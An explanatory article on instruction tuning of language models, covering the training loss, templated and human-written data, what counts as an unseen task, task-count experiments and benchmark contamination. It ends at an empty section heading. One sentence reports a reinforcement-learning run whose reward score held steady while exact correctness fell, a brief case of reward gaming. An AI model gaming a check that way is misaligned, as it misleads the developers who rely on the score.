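# Instruction tuning of large language models: task variety, unseen tasks, cost and annotator bias

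## How instruction tuning works

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out written requests. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on instructions paired with good answers. These examples cover many tasks, meaning kinds of mapping from input to output, such as translating or summarising. Developers hope the model will then also handle instructions that were not in its training data. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested this on a model they called FLAN. Within months, OpenAI was using a related method commercially. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented InstructGPT, a group of models trained partly on human-written answers, as the new default for OpenAI's customers.

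Instruction tuning starts with a base model, a neural network that has been pretrained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This procedure treats a request like any other text to be continued.

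When OpenAI gave its base model GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", the model produced another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and then similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. On the web, a line like the prompt may well appear in a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. Verma (2026) notes in *What Broke & Why* that a base model may similarly follow "What is the capital of France?" with questions about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in series. The model may well contain the facts for a good answer, but it lacks a strong tendency to produce that answer in response to a request, and instruction tuning supplies that tendency.

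### A training example and its loss

An instruction-tuning example consists of an instruction and an answer, and often an input that the instruction applies to. The instruction might be "Translate this sentence into French", the input "The dog runs" and the answer "Le chien court". A request to name a river in Peru needs no separate input. Software joins the parts into one sequence and usually adds markers to show where the user's text ends and the model's begins. People who write or judge these examples are called annotators, and sometimes another model does this work instead.

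Instruction tuning is one use of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a model to reproduce given answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives another example of SFT, in which a general-purpose model is further trained on radiological images. Developers often write "SFT", though, when they mean the instruction-tuning stage.

The quantity that training reduces is the negative log-likelihood of the answer. Let I stand for the instruction together with any input, and C₁ to Cₙ for the tokens of the answer. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, defines the loss in a form equivalent to this:

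L = −[log P(C₁ | I) + log P(C₂ | I, C₁) + … + log P(Cₙ | I, C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)]

Each P is the probability that the model currently assigns to the correct token, given the instruction and the earlier tokens in the answer. A probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, and a small probability adds a lot. The following table shows the calculation for the French answer. It uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms, and assumes for simplicity that each word is one token.

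| Answer token | Text the model has before it | Probability at first | Loss at first | Probability later | Loss later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | instruction and input | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| chien | the same, plus "Le" | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| court | the same, plus "Le chien" | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Whole answer | | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, at first 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.10, and its loss is the sum of the token losses, which equals −log 0.10, or 2.30. More than half of that loss comes from the third token, "court", so the training step, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output), acts most strongly on that token. When the model predicts "court", the preceding text is always the annotator's "Le chien", even if the model would have started differently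 on its own. Training therefore takes less computation, because one pass through the network scores every token of the answer. It also means that training does not reward an equally good translation in other words.

Real training runs calculate the loss in the same way, but over far more tokens. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps. If this loss is an average per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 28% to 74%.

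The sum above contains no terms for the instruction's tokens. The network receives them as context, but developers usually mask them out of the loss because the model will have to write answers, not users' requests. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which follows the published training recipe of the open model OLMo 2, still computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens.

Masking the instruction tokens is a convention, and Shi tested training without it. Including those tokens in the loss helped most when instructions were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. On one such set of 13,533 examples, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 4.4% to 9.8%, with GPT-4 as the judge. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the win rate stayed at about 33%.

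Shi's explanation is overfitting, because a model that trains only on a few short answers soon starts to memorise them. The losses are consistent with this. After training on LIMA, the model that had also learned to predict instructions had a slightly higher loss on its own training answers (1.45 against 1.37) and a lower loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). But learning to predict LIMA's instructions did not change the win rate, so a lower loss on new answers does not always produce answers that a judge prefers.

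### Templates and written demonstrations

Instruction data can come from existing datasets. Researchers had spent years collecting labelled examples for separate tasks, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. A template turns each example into an instruction with an answer. For film reviews, the template could be the question "Is this review positive or negative?" followed by a gap for the review, and the existing label becomes the answer.

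Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets, about 620 in all, and gave every example one of its dataset's templates at random. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that the model had to, for example, write a film review instead of classifying one. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers at the end of the instruction. Without this list, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which leaves too little on the exact word "yes" and distorts a comparison with "no".

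Templates are cheap, but the tasks are limited to those researchers had already collected, and many of the answers are a single label. Another approach is to have people write the answers from scratch. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to produce training data for InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors wrote answers, known as demonstrations, to about 13,000 training prompts, most of which they had also written. The rest came from OpenAI's customers. About 57% of the customers' requests called for open-ended writing, whereas academic datasets lean towards classification and question answering, which are easy to score.

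Ouyang and colleagues compared templated data with demonstrations. They trained the largest GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from the FLAN collection, and separately on a similar collection called T0. Both models handled customers' requests about as well as an untuned GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, but worse than GPT-3 trained on the 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The test may have favoured the model trained on demonstrations, because some of its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. The comparison is good evidence that training data should resemble the eventual use, but weaker evidence that templates are a poor source in general.

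### How it differs from neighbouring methods

A base model can often do a task without further training if the prompt contains solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting. For example, if a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth English sentence, the likely continuation is a French translation of the fourth. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains the instruction but no solved examples. Both terms describe the prompt, so they apply to any model, tuned or not. Wei and colleagues, for instance, also tested the instruction-tuned model FLAN with solved examples, each phrased as an instruction.

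Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the examples must be included in every new request, where they take up space. GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on tasks such as reading comprehension. Wei and colleagues suggest this may be because a prompt without examples looks too little like the pretraining text. Instruction tuning is meant to close the performance gap by changing the weights once.

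A solved example can also include the working. In one of Shi's training examples, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The answer shows that two cans hold six balls, and that five plus six is 11. Reasoning steps written out before the final answer are called a chain of thought, and a long one may include checking and backtracking. These steps can appear in a few-shot prompt or in the training data. In training they are ordinary answer tokens, so each step adds terms to the loss.

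Fine-tuning on a single task also changes the model's weights, but it teaches the model only one mapping from inputs to outputs. A model that only sorts film reviews needs no instruction, because its task never varies. In a common version that Shi describes, developers add a small output layer to the network, which then produces a label instead of free text. The resulting model can be very good at its task, but the next task requires another round of training.

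Wei and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks needs instructions by comparing their method, FLAN, with two variants that left them out. In one, the model was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs" and "Le chien court", with nothing to indicate the task. In the other, a short tag with the names of the task and dataset came before each input. Both variants did substantially worse than FLAN on types of task left out of training. The first comparison is a little unfair because the researchers tested that model with full instructions, a format that wasn't in its training. But they also tested the tagged model with tags, and it still did worse than FLAN.

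In training on human preferences, annotators compare several of the model's outputs instead of writing a target answer. Ouyang and colleagues used a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, was trained to predict those rankings. Further training then made high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Both methods can favor a good answer whatever its wording, unlike a loss computed on one fixed answer.

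Ouyang and colleagues' raters ranked four approaches on customers' requests, from worst to best: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, GPT-3 trained on demonstrations, and GPT-3 trained on demonstrations and then on preferences. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which had both kinds of training, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. Because they include the effect of preference training, both figures overstate what instruction tuning does alone.

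For some tasks, a program can judge the outcome by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or by running code against its tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes its own attempts, and training raises the probability of those that pass. Verma contrasts this with SFT, which raises the likelihood of tokens that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the model's own tokens. The model can therefore find a solution that no annotator demonstrated. However, the check has to measure what the training is meant to improve. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

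### The order of training stages

Reinforcement learning needs some attempts that succeed and some that fail, which is the main reason instruction tuning usually comes first. Verma's search agent at first wrote malformed queries, so every attempt failed the format check and received the same reward, and the model could not learn. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed, and the model began to learn with the reward function unchanged.

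Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole sequence for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The version that writes out its reasoning goes through these stages:

1. pretraining
2. midtraining, on a smaller selection of text chosen for skills such as mathematics and code
3. long-context extension, on long documents
4. SFT, the instruction-tuning stage
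5. preference training with DPO
6. reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. Developers choose the order of the stages after SFT. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes reinforcement learning across many environments straight after SFT, with RLHF last. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also describes RLHF after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with a separate stage for software engineering in between. Even SFT is optional in principle, since Ettinger and colleagues also released research models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

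The boundary between the base model and instruction tuning has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for the later stages. Their base model has therefore trained on instructions before instruction tuning begins, so GPT-3's reply to the moon-landing prompt is a poor guide to what such a model would write.

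## What counts as an unseen task

Researchers use unseen tasks, which they keep out of the tuning data, to test whether instruction tuning carries over to new requests. They disagree about how different a task must be to count as unseen. The table gives five meanings, roughly from least to most strict, for a model that has learned, among other things, to sort one website's film reviews into positive and negative.

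| What is new | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Other reviews from the same website |
| Wording | Reviews from that website, with the question phrased differently |
| Dataset | Restaurant reviews from another source |
| Task type | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, when no training task asked for this |
| Combination of skills | Summarising a review in French, when training covered summarising and translating only separately |

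The order is approximate. A combined task can be easier than a new type of task, because training may have covered every part of it.

A result can hold for one sense of "unseen" and fail for another. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on sets of 16 to 1,024 tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, scores rose on task categories absent from training and on new datasets from familiar categories, but stayed flat on new examples of the training tasks.

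### How studies count tasks

The word "task" also varies in meaning. Iyer and colleagues use it interchangeably with "dataset", but they sometimes make several tasks from one source, such as question answering and question rewriting. Each task can have several prompt templates and belongs to a broader category. Their figures for three collections show how much the choice of unit matters. The last column is the product of the two before it.

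| Collection | Categories | Tasks | Prompts per task | Prompts in all, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 76 | 1,613 | 1.0 | 1,600 |
| PromptSource | 51 | 280 | 5.7 | 1,600 |
| FLAN | 12 | 70 | 8.5 | 600 |

Super-NaturalInstructions has almost six times as many tasks as PromptSource but the same number of prompts. Sources also differ on the size of FLAN, which Wei and colleagues put at 62 datasets. FLAN's reversed templates make counting harder still because they turn one dataset into two kinds of task. Iyer and colleagues removed these templates to keep their task categories distinct.

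Adding up collections can also overstate variety, because they overlap. The question-answering dataset SQuAD, for example, appears in almost all of the eight collections that Iyer and colleagues merged.

### FLAN's held-out clusters

Some earlier researchers had called a task unseen if its dataset was missing from training. Wei and colleagues chose a stricter rule for FLAN in 2021. They sorted the 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. A dataset counted as unseen only if training had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. To test translation, they left every translation dataset out of training. Each cluster they tested needed its own tuned model, so the published FLAN scores come from several models.

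All of these models started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. FLAN beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when both were tested zero-shot. It also beat GPT-3 on ten datasets when only GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt.

These counts use the template that did best on a separate set of labelled examples for each dataset. A user with a truly new task would have no such examples, and the choice of template could matter a great deal. On CB, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, FLAN scored 83.9% with the best of its ten templates and 64.1% on average over all of them. CB is an extreme case because it has only 56 test questions. Wei and colleagues also report the averages, which are a better guide to how well FLAN would do with an ordinary instruction.

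They then tested whether training on more clusters helped. They held out three clusters (textual entailment, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning) and trained on between one and seven of the others, adding the clusters with the most datasets first. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. Each new cluster also brought new datasets, so the gains may have come from more types of task, more datasets or both. With the seven clusters fixed, using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%, but using more templates per dataset hardly helped.

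FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven datasets that test commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a word such as "it" refers to). Most of these tasks involve finishing a sentence or passage. Wei and colleagues argue that pretraining already teaches a model to continue text, so an instruction adds little. The figures suggest a lack of benefit more than damage. Accuracy went from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag, for instance, and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande. One of the three gains was large, from 79.5% to 92.2% on a test of choosing story endings.

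### Model size

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models on the held-out clusters but made the three smallest worse. The researchers suggested that learning about 40 training tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents both the result and this explanation.

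Later work does not support a general limit at 8 billion parameters. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes instruction tuning as effective in models from 77 million to 540 billion parameters. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) describes work in which RoBERTa models, which are much smaller and do not generate text, were tuned on classification tasks rewritten as statements. They matched or exceeded the zero-shot scores of several models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the comparison covers only classification, which does not require the model to write an answer.

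*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) is the evidence people cite most often against the FLAN results, but it is weaker than it looks. Its model, T0, often outperformed others many times its size. But T0 has 11 billion parameters, which is between the sizes of FLAN's 8-billion and 68-billion models, so it doesn't contradict the result for either one. Wei and colleagues themselves cite a more direct counterexample, an experiment by Mishra and others in which a 140-million-parameter model improved on unseen tasks. That model had solved examples in its prompts, whereas the FLAN test was zero-shot.

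This difference may matter for very small models. *CLASS-IT* (2025) tested models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Instruction tuning helped these models somewhat after further training on a specific task, but the benefit was less apparent zero-shot.

These studies differ in architecture, pretraining data, task mixture and test format, so comparing them cannot show which factor caused FLAN's losses. Wei and colleagues also used only one split of training and test clusters when they tested the effect of model size, and acknowledged that averaging over several would have been better. The harm at 8 billion parameters is best read as a finding about one family of models and one set of tasks in 2021.

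### Where the held-out rule is hard to apply

Holding out a whole cluster keeps its tasks unseen only if the other clusters are really different from it. Textual entailment asks whether one sentence follows from another. Paraphrase detection asks whether two sentences mean the same, or in other words whether each follows from the other. Researchers have traditionally treated these as separate tasks, but training a model on one also teaches it much of the other. Wei and colleagues therefore left paraphrase detection out of training when they tested entailment, and left entailment out when they tested paraphrase detection. They made similar exceptions for a cluster that combines reading comprehension with commonsense reasoning, and they concede that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

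Different clusters can also share source material, so a test passage can appear in the training data under another instruction. Iyer and colleagues checked for this by counting the examples that shared a run of 13 tokens in each pair of training and test tasks. They then inspected by hand about 14,000 pairs in which more than 1% of the test set overlapped, and removed one task from a pair if training on one would give an unfair advantage on the other. They kept pairs that only shared a broad source, such as Wikipedia, if the answers were unrelated.

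Neither safeguard covers pretraining. Before instruction tuning, LaMDA-PT was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens, about a tenth of them non-English. Its translation scores suggest that it had already learned to translate. From French to English, the base model scored 7.2 zero-shot on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and 34.7 with solved examples in the prompt. FLAN, with no translation in its instruction data, scored 35.5 zero-shot. Instruction tuning seems to have let users get good translations without supplying examples, rather than teaching the model a new skill.

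In these studies, an "unseen" task is one absent from the instruction data. On ANLI R1, a difficult entailment dataset where guessing would give 33.3%, the base model scored 39.6% without solved examples in the prompt and 39.0% with them. FLAN, which was tuned on other tasks, reached 47.7% zero-shot, so the tuning helped where a few examples did not. Entailment may still not have been new to the model, since the pretraining text contains many arguments and inferences.

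Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, make a related distinction between an unfamiliar instruction and an unfamiliar task. Their theory concerns prompts with solved examples, not tuning, and treats prompting as a way of picking out a task that the model met in pretraining. If N is the number of examples, the error in the model's predicted probability is eventually at most

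βe^(−αN) + ε

α measures how well each example distinguishes the intended task from other possible tasks, β covers the difficulties that do not grow with N, and ε is the gap between the real model and the idealised one. The pairs "Japan, Tokyo" and "France, Paris" give a low α because they fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". "Australia, Sydney" rules out "name the capital". Under further assumptions, enough examples can also overcome an unfamiliar instruction if the prompt uses it consistently. But if the task itself was absent from pretraining, the idealised model gives it a probability of zero however many examples the prompt contains.

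### Recent tests of new wording

Models have often failed even when only the wording of an instruction was new. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction in each training run, and tested them on ten paraphrases that were not in training. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. After training with the shortest of the instructions, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.55.

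Training cut the standard deviation of scores by 54% to 71% in the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. The 8-billion-parameter model was already fairly stable, and its spread did not change reliably. All of these models had been through general instruction tuning before the experiment, so the large initial range shows that such tuning does not guarantee stability.

The scoring method can change the conclusion. On a second task, judging whether products match a search, Choi had the tuned 8-billion-parameter model write its answer, and the spread between wordings seemed to increase. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, the increase did not appear. Invalid answers cannot explain the difference, because more than 99% of the written answers were valid labels.

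Other tests separate new wording from new demands. IFEval is a benchmark of requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes a way to add instruction-following ability to a reasoning model by merging models. The researchers had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each of 200 IFEval requests. The merged model's accuracy on the paraphrases was 1.01 times its accuracy on the originals, so rewording did not lower its accuracy.

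*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 conditions that are not among IFEval's 25. Models that did well on IFEval scored much lower on IFBench, although the kind of task and the scoring method were the same. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to a small set of known conditions. But some of the new conditions may be harder, which would lower scores even without overfitting.

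There is also evidence of wider transfer. *VerIF* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on five types of condition: length, keyword, format, content and style. The model improved on most types in IFEval, including some outside those five. It improved more on the types covered in training, and showed no clear improvement on two other types, including one concerning the language of the answer.

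### Recent tests of combined tasks

*Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) describes an instruction as a set of skills that the model must use together. By this definition, a task can be unseen even if every skill in it is familiar. *OMEGA* (2025) applies a demanding version of this idea to mathematics. Each test problem requires the model to integrate two skills it learned separately, rather than just apply one after the other.

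Results depend heavily on whether the model has practised every part of the new task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes training a model on basic operations with data structures, then testing it on harder structures. One of these, the KD-tree, also requires dividing a set of points along a chosen dimension, which the model had not practised. Transfer to such tasks was weak. Gains were also only modest when the researchers restated familiar formal problems as realistic situations in ordinary language, although the underlying procedure was the same.

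To test a combined task whose steps they could control, Tong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on six-digit addition and then gave it seven-digit addition. One plan divided the problem into operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition and multiplication by 10. The other plan included seven-digit additions among its steps. The model was more stable from step to step with the familiar operations. With the unfamiliar ones, it did worse than when it answered without a plan. Breaking up a new task therefore helps only if the model can do the pieces, and errors in the pieces accumulate.

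### Benchmark contamination

Even a held-out task is not unseen if its test questions have leaked into the training data. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores. To check for it after training, Wei and colleagues compared each test example with the pretraining text and called it clean if no run of words (usually about 13) matched. In DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, only 61 of 9,536 examples were clean, but nearly all the matches were in the passages, and none covered both a question and its answer. Across all datasets, Wei and colleagues found no pattern of lower scores on clean examples.

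Such a check finds copied text but misses rewording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", which are training items that could teach a model to solve a test item even if the text is different. For a test problem about flattening a nested list, for example, they found a training document with a differently written function that did the same job. They searched all the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 and 1% of its pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short programs, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces programming problems. No single published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

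To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half, so the model had also improved on items whose duplicates it had not trained on. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, but this is weak evidence about transfer to new datasets because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that benchmark.

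The researchers also mixed in duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate, and still saw gains of 10 to 11 points on MuSR items without duplicates in training. They had found no MuSR duplicates in the parts of Olmo 3's data they searched, so they wrote their own. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of contamination can raise scores, but it doesn't measure how much contamination has inflated Olmo 3's actual MuSR score.

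This definition of a duplicate is broad, and a critic could say that a model that has learned to flatten lists from other code has simply learned to program. The more tasks a training set contains, the more often it will include an equivalent of a test question, which makes contamination hard to distinguish from task variety.

Developers now filter their data before training, some more thoroughly than others. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, describes a search of all their training data for runs of eight tokens that also occur in benchmarks. The search covered 208 benchmarks, and the team removed matches for the 18 on which it reports results. The highest rate of contamination was 0.026% of documents, in the reasoning data for supervised fine-tuning. The paper notes that this method cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

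NVIDIA's method, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), is designed to catch those as well. Two measures of similarity pick out suspicious training samples, and a language model then judges each one. The 20,671 samples NVIDIA removed were only about 0.09% of its post-training data, but they matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks it checked. Leaked questions can also lead developers to keep a worse version of the model, because they use the same benchmarks to choose between versions.

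Outsiders who cannot inspect the training data have to look for signs in the model itself that it has seen the test items. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) describes two main ways to do this, which are to look for unusually confident or otherwise abnormal probabilities on test items and to check whether the model can recover withheld parts of an answer. Testers can also paraphrase the questions, but the results are hard to interpret. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), accuracy on grade-school science questions fell after rewording, which could mean that the models had memorised the originals or that they were sensitive to phrasing. The model-written paraphrases also sometimes changed the meaning.

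*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) proposes correcting for contamination at inference time instead of cleaning the data. The method uses the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, as a reference. This may help when the leak occurred during fine-tuning, but the pretrained model is a poor reference if its own training data included the test questions.

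## How many tasks, and how many examples of each

"Task variety" can refer to four things: the number of tasks, the number of examples of each, how much the tasks differ in meaning, and how evenly developers divide the training among them. These can change independently. For example, a collection of a thousand tasks may contain only slightly different ways to classify reviews, and a collection of fifty very different tasks may take most of its examples from one of them. Many experiments change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

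### Tasks and examples in Super-NaturalInstructions

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Their 88 contributors adapted existing datasets, reused intermediate steps from earlier annotation projects (such as rating the quality of a question) and made up simple tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a written definition, averaging 57 words. The researchers kept at most 6,500 examples per task to stop large datasets from dominating.

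Super-NaturalInstructions reserved 12 task types for testing, which gave 119 English test tasks and 35 in other languages. For the English experiments, it trained models on 757 tasks, after dropping every task that shared a source dataset with a test task.

Like T0, the resulting model, Tk-Instruct, builds on Google's T5 family of models. Its prompts contained the task's definition and two solved examples, so the results are few-shot. The scores use ROUGE-L, which measures text overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. It is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer, even if other words come in between.

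| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 English test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a solved example | none | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

The last row is an estimate of the upper limit, from a model trained on 1,000 examples of each test task. Training on other tasks raised T5's score from 30.2 to 62.0, or 72% of the way to that limit. Labelled examples of the test tasks themselves would add roughly the remaining 12.3 points.

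Tk-Instruct's lead over the much larger InstructGPT is weaker evidence that task variety helps. Tk-Instruct was trained on prompts with the same layout as the test prompts, and most tasks in the collection have short answers, whereas OpenAI trained InstructGPT largely for open-ended requests. T0 was also trained on many tasks but barely beat untuned T5. Wang and colleagues suspect that its training prompts were too different in style from the test prompts.

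They then varied the number of tasks, using a T5 with 3 billion parameters. Its scores on unseen tasks rose log-linearly, by about 2.3 points per doubling of the number of training tasks, from 48.4 with 128 tasks to 54.3 with all 757. At that rate, closing the 12.3-point gap would take more than five further doublings, to about 30,000 tasks. This is a rough estimate, because the gap was measured on a larger model and the trend may not continue that far.

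More examples of each task helped much less. Scores levelled off at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 across 757 tasks, out of about 5 million in the whole collection. Wang and colleagues warn that using many more lengthens training and risks overfitting to the training tasks. This number probably depends on the kind of task. A model may need few examples to learn which of three labels to write, but 64 worked solutions may not be enough for mathematics.

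More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128.

The researchers chose each set of training tasks at random, so the larger sets probably also contained more types of task. The experiment separates the effect of having more tasks from that of having more examples per task, but not from that of having tasks that differ more in meaning.

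### The Flan Collection and its sources

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, merged the original FLAN datasets with Super-NaturalInstructions and the collection behind T0. They added some reasoning, dialogue and programming tasks, bringing the total to 1,836 by their main count. They then trained T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks and on the full set. Every subset included the same eight tasks, so the researchers could see how adding others affected tasks the model had already learned.

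Average scores on those eight trained tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell. Larger models peaked at a higher number of tasks and then fell less, perhaps because they had more capacity to share among tasks. Iyer and colleagues found flat scores on training tasks with a larger model, which fits this pattern.

Longpre and colleagues tested performance on unseen tasks with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Scores rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, and only the smallest model, T5-Small, peaked before the full set of tasks. The models had not trained on MMLU, but they had trained on other multiple-choice questions, so the type of task was not entirely new. This makes MMLU a less demanding test than the task types Wang and colleagues held out of training.

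One source, Super-NaturalInstructions, supplied 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks, or about 85%. Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on all the sources with equal weights, then left out one source at a time. With every source included, the model scored 47.3 on MMLU. Leaving out Super-NaturalInstructions lowered the score by only 0.5 points, to 46.8. Leaving out the original FLAN data lowered it by 1.6 points, and leaving out the T0 data that FLAN did not already contain lowered it by 2.6.

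The same base model also scored lower on MMLU after training on Super-NaturalInstructions alone (35.6 zero-shot) than after training on the original FLAN data alone (41.4), which had only 62 datasets. Format may explain part of the gap, since Super-NaturalInstructions uses long definitions. Iyer and colleagues had also linked its limited benefit to its unusual format. Longpre and colleagues warn that performance may saturate when too many tasks come from one source. They caution against expecting further gains beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to variety and quality.

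This makes the steady rise on MMLU harder to interpret. A random subset of 200 tasks would contain about 30 from outside Super-NaturalInstructions, and the full set contains 280 such tasks. The gains may have come largely from those tasks, in which case the total number of tasks is a poor measure of what helped.

### Reversed tasks, source weights and prompt formats

Longpre and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and retrained the 3-billion-parameter model.

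| Training data | Trained tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| Without balanced sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 |

Like those in the original FLAN templates, the reversed tasks have the model write the question from the answer. Longpre and colleagues call this input inversion. Removing these tasks lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.6 points but did not lower scores on the trained tasks. Reversal helped even though the collection already had well over a thousand tasks.

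Balancing means choosing how much of the training comes from each source. Longpre and colleagues ranked the sources by their effect on MMLU and then set the weights partly by judgement. Super-NaturalInstructions, which has 85% of the tasks, received about 25% of the weight. Because they used MMLU to choose the weights, the gain on MMLU may be partly a result of selection. But balancing also raised the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, from 15.1 to 26.2.

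How much the chosen weights help depends on what they are compared with. In the leave-one-out experiment, the model trained with them scored 48.1 on MMLU, only 0.8 points above the one trained with equal weights. An even split among sources may therefore be a reasonable starting point, even if an even split among tasks would give one source far too much influence.

The researchers also varied the mix of zero-shot and few-shot training prompts. Making as little as 5% of the prompts few-shot substantially improved zero-shot scores, and adding at least 10% zero-shot prompts improved few-shot scores. The researchers had expected a trade-off, with few-shot prompts helping few-shot tests at the expense of zero-shot ones. The exact proportion of few-shot prompts mattered little between 10% and 90%. On zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, however, the model did slightly better without few-shot training prompts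 (27.6 against 26.2). Removing the examples with written reasoning lowered MMLU scores.

A comparison with OPT-IML, the models Iyer and colleagues trained, shows that a task count can explain little about performance. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in the Flan Collection, yet their 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3 on MMLU zero-shot, against 49.1 for a 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML model. Differences in pretraining, templates or task mixture could each explain the result.

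### Measuring differences in meaning

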